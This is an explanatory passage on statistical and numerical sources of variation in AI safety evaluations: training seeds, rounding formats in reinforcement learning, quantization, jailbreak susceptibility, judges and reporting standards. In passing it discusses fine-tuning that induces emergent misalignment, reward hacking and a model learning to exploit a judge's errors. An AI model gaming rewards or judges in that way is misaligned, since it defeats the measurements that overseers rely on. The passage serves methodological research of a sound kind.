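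OpenAI doesn't provide suitable intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate and don't state how many seeds they used for GPT-4o.

The starting gap is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-4o scores 77.0% and 90.4% on the same test, a gap of only 1.34 on the ten-point scale. If the two gaps come from separate training runs, the effect varied by about a point between runs. With the smaller gap as the baseline, the lower learning rate would have removed 58% of the misalignment.

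### Answer length and the number of questions

A result can repeat with every seed and still be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. The risky advice caused emergent misalignment, and about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to reverse it. The misalignment didn't return even when they trained the model on risky advice again.

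Rao and colleagues then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make a recovered model misaligned again. Repeating the original runs with other seeds would probably have confirmed the wrong conclusion, because every run would have used the same mismatched data.

A small set of questions can also exaggerate the differences between training runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule. They looked for schedules under which the model learned the advice at least as well but became less misaligned elsewhere. On the 24 questions that earlier studies had used, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 and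 320 questions, it was 1.5 to 4.1 points.

Randomness in the replies can't explain the larger figure, because Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of the 24 questions. More likely, each training run produces a model that does unusually well or badly on particular questions, and these differences average out only over a large set of questions. Two models trained with different seeds may therefore differ by 15 points on two dozen questions but be almost equally misaligned overall.

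## Rounding differences during training

Rounding differences, like a change of seed, can produce a different model from the same data and settings. Researchers have studied this effect most in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

### Two programs with the same weights

RL systems usually use one program, the sampler, to write the replies and another, the trainer, to adjust the weights. The sampler writes one token at a time, while the trainer processes whole replies and recalculates the probability of every token. Both hold the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and can round at different points. As *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains, one program may round an intermediate result to BF16 while the other keeps it in FP32, even if both return BF16 numbers.

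If μ is the sampler's probability and π the trainer's, the ratio for a reply y of T tokens is

π(y)/μ(y) = π(y₁)/μ(y₁) × π(y₂)/μ(y₂) × … × π(y_T)/μ(y_T)

where each factor is for one token, given the tokens before it. The table shows how an error of 0.1% per token affects the ratio for the whole reply.

| Length of reply | Error always in the same direction | Errors of random sign (typical size) |
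|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 tokens | about 22,000 | 1.11 |

Real errors mostly have random signs, but a small part of the error always has the same sign. Suppose the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, while the trainer gives both 50%. The sampler picks the first token slightly more often, and the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is below one for that token. On average, this lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.0002 per token, or by 2 over 10,000 tokens, which makes the reply about seven times less probable under the trainer than under the sampler. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this one-sided part was 7% to 10% of the average error per token during normal training and reached 51% as training began to fail.

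RL algorithms assume that the replies come from the model being trained. When they don't, some replies count too much and others too little. In theory, this can be corrected by multiplying each reply's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated it. But for long replies, a few huge ratios can dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the ratios or discard replies with extreme ones, which brings back some of the bias. Zhu and colleagues found that the typical error on a token was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step, so it can easily obscure the step's effect.

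### The FP16 study

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blamed the problem on BF16. Their main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should raise its accuracy on them to nearly 100%.

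In BF16, the accuracy of GRPO, a common RL algorithm, peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the ratio for each token delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Discarding replies with a large overall ratio kept training stable but slow, and accuracy never passed 95%. When both programs used FP16, a simple algorithm that only multiplies by the ratio reached 99%.

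FP16 also made training more stable or faster for a 3-billion-parameter model, a 14-billion-parameter model, adapters, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The result is unlikely to be due to chance because it held across so many settings.

Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to FP16's three extra mantissa bits, which made the mismatch over whole replies about 24 times smaller. Training in BF16 was also stable when the sampler used FP32, which supports their explanation, although sampling then took nearly three times as long. Before any RL, the model scored similarly in all three formats on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition (29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32), so BF16 did not simply make the model worse at answering questions.

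The differences between RL algorithms almost disappeared in FP16, so some of an algorithm's apparent advantage in BF16 may come from tolerating rounding errors better.

### Replies to the study

In later experiments, FP16 also reduced the mismatch but did not always improve the result. In *Relax* (2026), the average difference in a token's log-probability fell from 0.0122 in BF16 to 0.0016 in FP16 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. If these differences were randomly positive or negative, the probability ratio for a 1,000-token reply would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 in BF16 and 1.05 in FP16. The FP16 run learned faster at first, reaching a positive reward after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

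Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is a problem of optimization as much as of rounding. They trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In their main BF16 run, the mismatch grew as the updates became noisier, and accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. Switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse in their experiment, but cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small even in BF16. They recommend halving the learning rate repeatedly after replies suddenly become longer, because the error builds up over the length of a reply.

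The two explanations are compatible, because rounding can start an error that unstable training then amplifies. The studies differ on which correction works. Discarding replies was the only correction that kept GRPO stable in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the only correction that prevented collapse was capping the ratio for each token. The studies used different models and settings, so a ranking of corrections from one set-up may not hold in another.

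Developers have not settled on FP16 as the standard fix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which sub-networks the sampler used for each token, makes the trainer use the same ones, and caps the remaining ratios. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same 8-bit floating-point format in the sampler and the trainer.

### Programs that match to the last bit

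Developers can also remove the mismatch completely by making both programs calculate identical probabilities. The batch-invariant kernels described earlier are not enough alone, because the two programs also divide the work among GPUs differently. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an early example. *Miles v0.1* (2026) and *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describe later systems, which the table compares with Zhu and colleagues' system.

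| System | Model | Effect of exact matching | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen3 1.7B | Higher reward over 100 steps | 2.4 times the time |
| *Miles v0.1* | Qwen3-4B-Base | Same reward curve | Slower sampling |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | No meaningful gain over 50 steps | 25% more time |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | No collapse over 300 steps | 2% less to 4% more time |

Jiang's test may have been too short to show a benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the matched and unmatched runs performed almost equally for the first 120 steps. The unmatched run collapsed after step 224, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while the matched run ended at 36.7%. Capping the ratio for each token delayed the collapse by just 20 steps.

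Zhu and colleagues ran each version once, but another group had already found that mismatched programs destabilised training with the same model and settings. Like exact matching, a combination of four corrections applied from step 200 prevented the collapse. That run ended at 35.8%, but the corrections made each step take 35% to 47% longer.

Matching the sampler and trainer only partially achieves much less than matching them fully. In BF16, token probabilities from two runs of the same program with the same configuration differed at least 95% as much as those from the sampler and trainer. Even changing one number inside the model by a single rounding step produced 69% to 91% of the usual difference on later tokens.

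The slowdown from exact matching has shrunk quickly. On Zhu and colleagues' hardware, an earlier system took 7 to 11 times as long per step as unmatched programs. Their own system avoids this slowdown by adding partial results as integers, which give the same sum in any order, or by dividing the work so that no partial results need adding. However, it needs more memory, and every new type of calculation needs a new routine in both programs.

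### Updates that never reach the sampler

Rounding also causes a mismatch between the trainer's and sampler's weights, which these comparisons can miss. Trainers commonly keep the weights in FP32 and send the sampler a BF16 copy after each step. Most updates are too small to change the copy, for the same reason that BF16 storage freezes weights during unlearning. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the copy's weights changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The sampler was therefore using a model 50 to 150 steps out of date.

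The usual check misses this delay if the trainer also rounds its weights to BF16 before calculating probabilities, because both programs then use the same outdated weights. Lowering the learning rate, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, makes this particular problem worse because even fewer updates are large enough to change the rounded weights.

To fix this, Gao and Gao make the copy with stochastic rounding, as Yuan and Yuan did for unlearning, and calculate the training loss on that same copy. In 25 comparisons between runs with matching seeds, their method scored more than a point higher in 18 and more than a point lower in one. If neither method were better, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten thousand tries. The average gain was 6.1 points.

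Individual runs were much less predictable. On logic puzzles, three runs with the new method ended between 62% and 70%. A fourth run, with the same seed as one of those three, fell to 34% in its last 15 steps.

### Training again from the same seed

Earlier work on image classifiers found that training runs with the same seed can produce different models. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports 100 training runs of a small classifier in which all sources of randomness varied. Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points, yet two runs classified 10.7% of the images differently. In otherwise identical runs, changing one bit of one starting weight caused about as much variation in accuracy as any other source of randomness.

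In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the full pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter language model twice, using the original seed, starting weights and data order. In a short test of such runs, the weights already differed by a few parts per million after the first step. After 100 steps, they differed by 1.9% between runs on the same machine and by 2.0% between runs on two different machines. After all 69,369 steps of the full pretraining, the distance between a repeated model and the original was 94% of the distance between models trained with different seeds.

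The team then gave every model the same safety training and sampled 20 replies to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they calculated the correlation between non-refusal rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts worked equally well on both models.

| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretrained model, different seeds for safety training | 0.985 |
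| Pretrained separately from the same seed | 0.844 |
| Pretrained on the same data from different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating the seed therefore preserved very little of a model's particular weaknesses. In a wider comparison of 25 datasets, even models pretrained on different data correlated at 0.779. The hardware mattered little, since the two repeated models correlated at 0.851 with each other and at 0.839 and 0.842 with the original, which another laboratory had trained on different GPUs. These same-seed results come from a single seed and dataset, so the exact figures could differ for others.

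The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four models also showed closer agreement between models that shared a pretraining run. This affects which attack appears strongest. The same template, out of 91, worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in safety-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

### Repeated safety training

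Rounding has a much smaller effect when safety training starts from the same pretrained model. Chang and colleagues measured this on seven collections of harmful and harmless prompts, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They repeated the model's last training stage, which teaches it to prefer better replies over worse ones. With the same seed, the refusal rate changed by no more than 1.6 points on any collection, compared with up to 7.6 points when they used different seeds for that stage.

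They also trained 12 other models a second time after changing how the GPUs shared the work in the first stage of safety training, which changed the order in which numbers were added. The largest change in refusal on any collection was 2.23 points. The correlation between the old and new models' weaknesses was 0.9999, so the same jailbreaks worked on both.

These measurements come closest to showing how training arithmetic affects refusal, but they compare only orders of addition within one number format. The models also learned from fixed examples, so there could be no numerical mismatch between a sampler and the trainer. Yuan and Yuan varied how the weights were rounded during refusal training, but the choice made a large difference only after 4-bit quantization.

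### What the mathematics results imply for safety training

No published experiment appears to have compared refusal or reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way) between RL runs in BF16 and FP16. The evidence that the choice of format has a large effect comes from mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Those results show that whether an RL run succeeds can depend on the number format. A safety paper that compares two RL methods in BF16 could find one worse only because its run became unstable. Developers would notice a complete collapse, but they could mistake a smaller drop in performance for a weakness of the method.

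The results don't show whether rounding makes a model refuse more or less. Like batch size at test time, the mismatch should affect short refusals less than it affects mathematics or models that reason at length before refusing.

Safety training also differs in its reward, which often comes from a judge model that is easier to fool than a mathematics checker. FP16 could help a model learn to refuse sooner, or to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on the same safety rewards in both formats, with several seeds for each, and check the replies with a different judge.

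## What a safety claim needs to report

Comparing BF16 with FP16 in safety training would take several seeds per format, because the comparison is between training methods. A company that only wants to know whether its released model refuses harmful requests can test that one model. Both reports might contain the same refusal rate, so readers need to know whether it describes a training method or a single model, and which steps the researchers repeated.

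### Claims and the runs they need

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This model refuses 90% of these 400 prompts | Sampled replies and judge verdicts |
| This model refuses 90% of requests of this kind | Replies and verdicts, over many different prompts |
| This 4-bit build refuses as often as the original | The same prompts on both versions, in the same program |
| 4-bit AWQ preserves refusal | Builds from several models, made with different tools and sample texts |
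| This training method raises refusal | Training runs with different seeds |
| Method A makes models safer than method B | Training runs of both methods, with equal effort spent on tuning |
| This safeguard withstands fine-tuning | Attacks and attack seeds, with the worst run reported |

A claim about a model's performance on a particular set of 400 prompts needs a different error bar from a claim about its performance on all similar requests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. A difference between two models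 can therefore be clear on the benchmark's own questions but not on similar questions in general.

NIST also recommends a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but their results on single questions were more consistent in the task about reading tables than in the one about logical fallacies. The same analysis of refusals would distinguish a model that always fulfils the same 10% of harmful requests from one that occasionally fulfils any of them. A developer can more easily fix the first model with targeted training.

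Testing a model on more prompts can't replace training more models. Suppose a training method produces models that refuse about 50% of requests, with a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. Testing one model on 400 prompts adds a sampling error of 2.5 points, so its score has a standard deviation of √(3² + 2.5²) = 3.9 points around the method's average. Using 4,000 prompts would lower this to 3.1 points, and no number of prompts could bring it below 3. Training a second model with a different seed, testing each on its own 400 prompts and averaging their scores would lower the standard deviation to 2.8 points with only 800 prompts in total.

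Seeds must also be varied at every training stage the claim generalizes over. A claim about safety training applied to one pretrained model needs only multiple safety-training seeds, but a claim about which jailbreaks work on models of a certain design needs separately pretrained models. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, weaknesses differed much more between separately pretrained models than between models that differed only in their safety-training seed. Similarly, unlearning runs that all start from one trained model don't show how much the results would vary across other trained models.

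### A paired comparison of two builds

Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts shows how to analyse a claim about one build. Both the original and the 4-bit build answered every prompt, so the prompts fall into four groups.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 | 220 |
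| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 67 prompts on which the versions differ. If quantization had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would then be about one in two million. A split of 36 to 31 would not have been unusual (p of about 0.6), even though churn would have been the same.

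The test shows that the shift is unlikely to be chance but doesn't show how large it is. The shift is (54 − 13)/400, or 10.3 points, and with b and c for the two kinds of change and n for the number of prompts, its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(67 − 41²/400) / 400 = 2.0 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.9 points. A researcher who treated the two rates as results from separate sets of prompts would get a margin of 6.7 points, because that method ignores that the same prompts were hard for both versions. They would then need three times as many prompts to match the paired precision. The 10.3-point shift would be clear either way, but a 5-point shift would be clear only with pairing.

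Kaya calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap, which doesn't need the formula. A program draws 400 prompts at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and keeps each prompt's two labels together. It calculates the shift, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results. The resulting interval for the drop was 6.2 to 14.0 points.

Both calculations assume that prompts are independent. If a test contains several versions of each request, the bootstrap should sample requests together with all their versions. Kaya did this for a second test, SORRY-Bench, by calculating the interval over its 120 questions.

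The interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Another judge, Llama Guard, also found a drop, but a smaller one of 7.2 points (3.5 to 11.0), so the size depends partly on the judge. The result is for this build only, since Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no clear shift.

### Many comparisons, no difference and no failures

A paper needs to state how many comparisons the researchers ran, because testing many builds will produce some shifts by chance and readers can't correct for this without the number. Kaya's 8-bit GGUF build of Llama complied with jailbreaks 2.8 points less often than the original (p = 0.027). This was one of four such comparisons. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, which raises this one to 0.11, so the difference is no longer significant.

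To show that two versions are alike, researchers should choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough. Kaya chose a margin of 5 points and used 90% intervals, which are standard for this test because they leave a 5% risk of error on each side. With a forced start, the judge's labels gave an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points for the 4-bit Llama build's shift, so it passed. The human labels gave almost the same estimate (+0.7 points), but their interval of −9.1 to +10.7 was too wide to show that the versions were alike.

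Scores of 0% and 100% need special care because the usual formula gives them an error of zero. Lanyon and colleagues warn that the formula is unreliable near these limits and suggest alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If an attack fails on all 150 prompts, its true success rate could still be about 2%, because an attack with that rate would fail 150 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.98^150).

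### Two training methods with five seeds each

Now suppose that a team trains five models with method A and five with method B, and that refusal rates have a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds for both. The standard error of the difference between the averages is

3 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 1.9 points

With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 rather than 1.96, so the margin of error is 4.4 points. If A's average is 3 points higher, A could be anywhere from 7.4 points better to 1.4 points worse.

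To plan the experiment, the team needs to decide what difference matters. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the true difference, the number of seeds for each method is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. For a difference of 2 points, the formula gives 35.3, so the team would need about 36 seeds for each method, or 72 training runs. The table gives the seed counts for larger differences, with a small correction for few runs.

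| True difference | Seeds for each method |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 36 |
| 3 points | 17 |
| 5 points | 7 |
| 10 points | 3 |

With five seeds each, the team would detect a true 2-point difference only about 15% of the time. When it did, the measured difference would average more than twice the true one, because smaller differences rarely reach significance. If journals and conferences favour significant results, published gains will therefore be too large even when every calculation is correct.

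The figure of 36 is uncertain because the team has to estimate the standard deviation first. If five seeds give an estimate of 3 points, the true value could be from 1.8 to 8.6 points. At 8.6 points, the team would need about 300 seeds per method.

### When 36 seeds are unaffordable

Few teams can train 72 language models to find out whether a 2-point difference is real. Teams can often reduce the noise instead, starting with the test. If the test samples one reply per prompt, some of the spread between seeds comes from sampling. Sampling several replies per prompt would reduce that spread with far less compute than training more models.

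The team can also run both methods from the same starting models and compare the results in pairs. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across starting models, about 20 pairs are enough, which takes 40 runs instead of 72. Pairing doesn't help if the scores are uncorrelated, so the team should report the difference for each pair to show how much it varies.

Smaller models allow more runs. Lanyon and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU in about ten minutes, so training with 36 seeds would take about six hours, plus the time for unlearning. A team could measure the variation across seeds on a model of that size, then run a few seeds on the large model. This is better than assuming no variation, but seeds may affect a large model more or less than a small one.

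Different laboratories could also each run a few seeds and pool the results, as long as they use the same code and publish every score. If a paper reports only an average, later researchers can't include its results in the pool.

If none of this is enough, the team should claim less. It can publish the interval and leave A and B unranked. A developer can still see from the interval that neither method is better by 10 points, and can choose between them on cost. Or the team can release the best model and report its refusal rate without crediting the method. If it does, it should retest that model on new prompts.

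### What to state

Most of the information readers need takes almost no effort to record. The table lists this information with cases where it affected a result or its interpretation.

| What to state | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|
| Training precision, including how the program stores the weights | With BF16 storage, 83% of the weights never changed during unlearning |
| Precision in testing and in deployment | Kaya's 4-bit Llama build complied with 10.3 points fewer jailbreaks than the original |
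| Quantizer, version, format, group size and any sample text | An unlearned model's verbatim score was 30.2 in FP4 and 1.4 in NF4 |
| Program that runs the model, its version and the chat template | Attack success on one model differed by up to 8.9 points between six programs |
| Type and number of GPUs, and batch setting | One reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of 30 problems in BF16 |
| Number of seeds at each stage, and the starting checkpoint | SalUn's 4-bit forget accuracy differed almost threefold between three seeds |
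| Judge, its version, temperature and cutoff, and its errors against human labels | One attack method ranked first under one judge and last under another |
| Source of the prompts, number of separate requests, and prompts used for tuning | Misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 registered ones |
| Temperature, length limit and attempts per prompt | Two attacks swapped places when both had the same number of attempts |
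| Failed and excluded runs | Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken |

The quantizer and the judge are worth testing, because changing them has moved scores by ten points or more. For short replies from a chat model, stating the batch setting is usually enough. Kadadekar recommends testing refusal at the batch setting the service will use, but the corrected rate of changed labels was only about 0.16%.

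A safety claim should report the judge's error rates against human labels as well as the name of the judge model. In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge caught about half of the replies that humans had labeled harmful and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. If a judge makes these errors equally often on two builds, it will measure a true shift of 10 points as less than 5. Kaya set a minimum for agreement between judge and human labels in advance and reported that agreement fell below it for two of the three models, so readers can tell how far to trust the judge's results.

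Leaving out failed runs can change a conclusion. Suppose four training runs produce models that refuse 80% of harmful requests and a fifth collapses to 30%. The average is 70%, but it becomes 80% if the researchers drop the fifth run as a technical fault. The exclusion might be right, but readers need to know about it. Kaya excluded the broken GPTQ build and reported that a second attempt, which kept some layers at 6 bits, failed in the same way. Excluding the broken build makes sense in a study of how rounding affects refusal, but it would be misleading in a claim that GPTQ is safe to use on that model.

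The most useful addition is a file with the label for every prompt, version and seed, because other researchers can then calculate shift, churn and paired intervals themselves. Researchers can publish this file without spreading harmful text. Kaya, for example, released every judge and human label with its prompt number but withheld the models' replies to harmful prompts.

### What official guidance asks for

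The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

The Code requires rigorous evaluations with valid and reproducible results. It lists large samples, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated tests under different conditions as ways to show this, but doesn't require any of them. Companies must, however, give their evaluators enough computing power for repeat runs. Its glossary and appendix on evaluations don't mention training seeds, quantization or numerical precision.

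Other parts of the Code could cover quantized models indirectly. A company must describe the versions of a model it offers and how their risks differ, and must report how scores compare across versions and test settings. The Code's glossary gives fine-tuned versions and versions with different tools as examples. A 4-bit version could reasonably count too, but a company might disagree. The Code would be clearer if it named quantization.

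The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation if, among other conditions, its model scores no higher on capability tests than a model already accepted as safe, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must allow a safety margin for measurement errors, but the Code doesn't say how to calculate it. Two models could look equal only because a test has few questions and therefore a wide interval, so the equivalence test described above would suit this rule well.

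*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the document draws on work by NIST and the UK AI Security Institute. It tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run several trials per question, check judges against human labels, and record which company served the model and any known quantization. It also warns that outputs vary at temperature zero and that a faulty chat template or a quantized copy can change a model's behaviour without anyone noticing.

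However, the guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes refusal tests and measures of how a model tends to behave, which are behind most of the claims in this field. A laboratory could apply the advice to refusal tests unchanged, because none of it is specific to capability tests. The guidance doesn't call for reporting training seeds, which is reasonable for outside evaluators who receive one finished model.

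In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance that its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft separates variation due to random replies from variation due to the choice of questions, and warns that factors such as the prompt's format can add more. The draft treats the number of trials per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because two systems can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Their evidence comes from AI agents tested five times per task, but Larsen's mixed refusal labels raise the same concern.

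In recent years, the checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has included a question about whether a paper reports suitable error bars and which sources of variation they capture. The answer would show if an unlearning paper's error bars cover only unlearning seeds. But authors may answer "no" if they give an acceptable reason, such as high computing costs. The checklist has no question about numerical precision.

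### Statements in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic states in the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". The company deserves credit for reporting an unfavourable result prominently. To judge the result, a reader also needs both rates, the number of requests and a paired confidence interval for the difference. The claim concerns one finished model, so it doesn't need results from several training seeds, but it would need them if the company attributed the change to a new training method.

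When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The strength of this claim of similarity depends on how large a difference the test could have missed. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would be similar too, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. That inference is sensible if both run at the same precision in the same software, which the statement doesn't specify. Kaya's original and 4-bit Llama models also share an underlying model, but they responded differently to jailbreaks.

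### Cost and large effects

The main objection to stricter standards is that they could make useful research impossible. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that getting an average 95% interval only 2 points wide for the corrected version of SSD would take 1,749 trained models. Even with their small image classifier, that is more than a month of computing on one machine. For a large language model it is infeasible, and requiring it would leave the field to the few companies that could pay.

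Many important findings also don't need such precision. Fraser and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, although individual runs differed by up to 9 points. Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised one unlearned model's verbatim score from 0.4 to 66. Repeating that experiment 36 times would have delayed the warning without making it much more convincing. The EU Code partly reflects this reasoning, since it calls for documentation in proportion to the risk, exempts quick routine tests from its stricter rules and allows small companies to give less detail.

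The objection is persuasive against requiring a fixed number of seeds, but not against requiring papers to report how they tested. Stating the quantizer, the judge and the number of runs takes minutes, and reporting an honest, wide interval takes no more work than reporting a misleadingly narrow one. Testing the deployed build takes one more test run.

Even a large effect needs some evidence that ordinary variation is small. A researcher with one run can borrow an estimate of that variation from similar experiments, but such estimates can be badly wrong. For example, SSD's forget accuracy varied far more between training seeds after a small correction to its code. Fraser and colleagues found that results from repeated tests generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original, so a researcher who measures noise only on the original may underestimate it for the fine-tuned models.

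Two or three runs of the main comparison are a reasonable minimum when the budget allows. That is too few to measure the variation well, but it will often reveal a result that depends on luck. Suppose two methods are each run three times, and scores for the same method vary by 3 points between seeds. If the methods' averages differ by 10 points, the difference is probably real. If they differ by 2 points, the paper can report the scores without ranking the methods.
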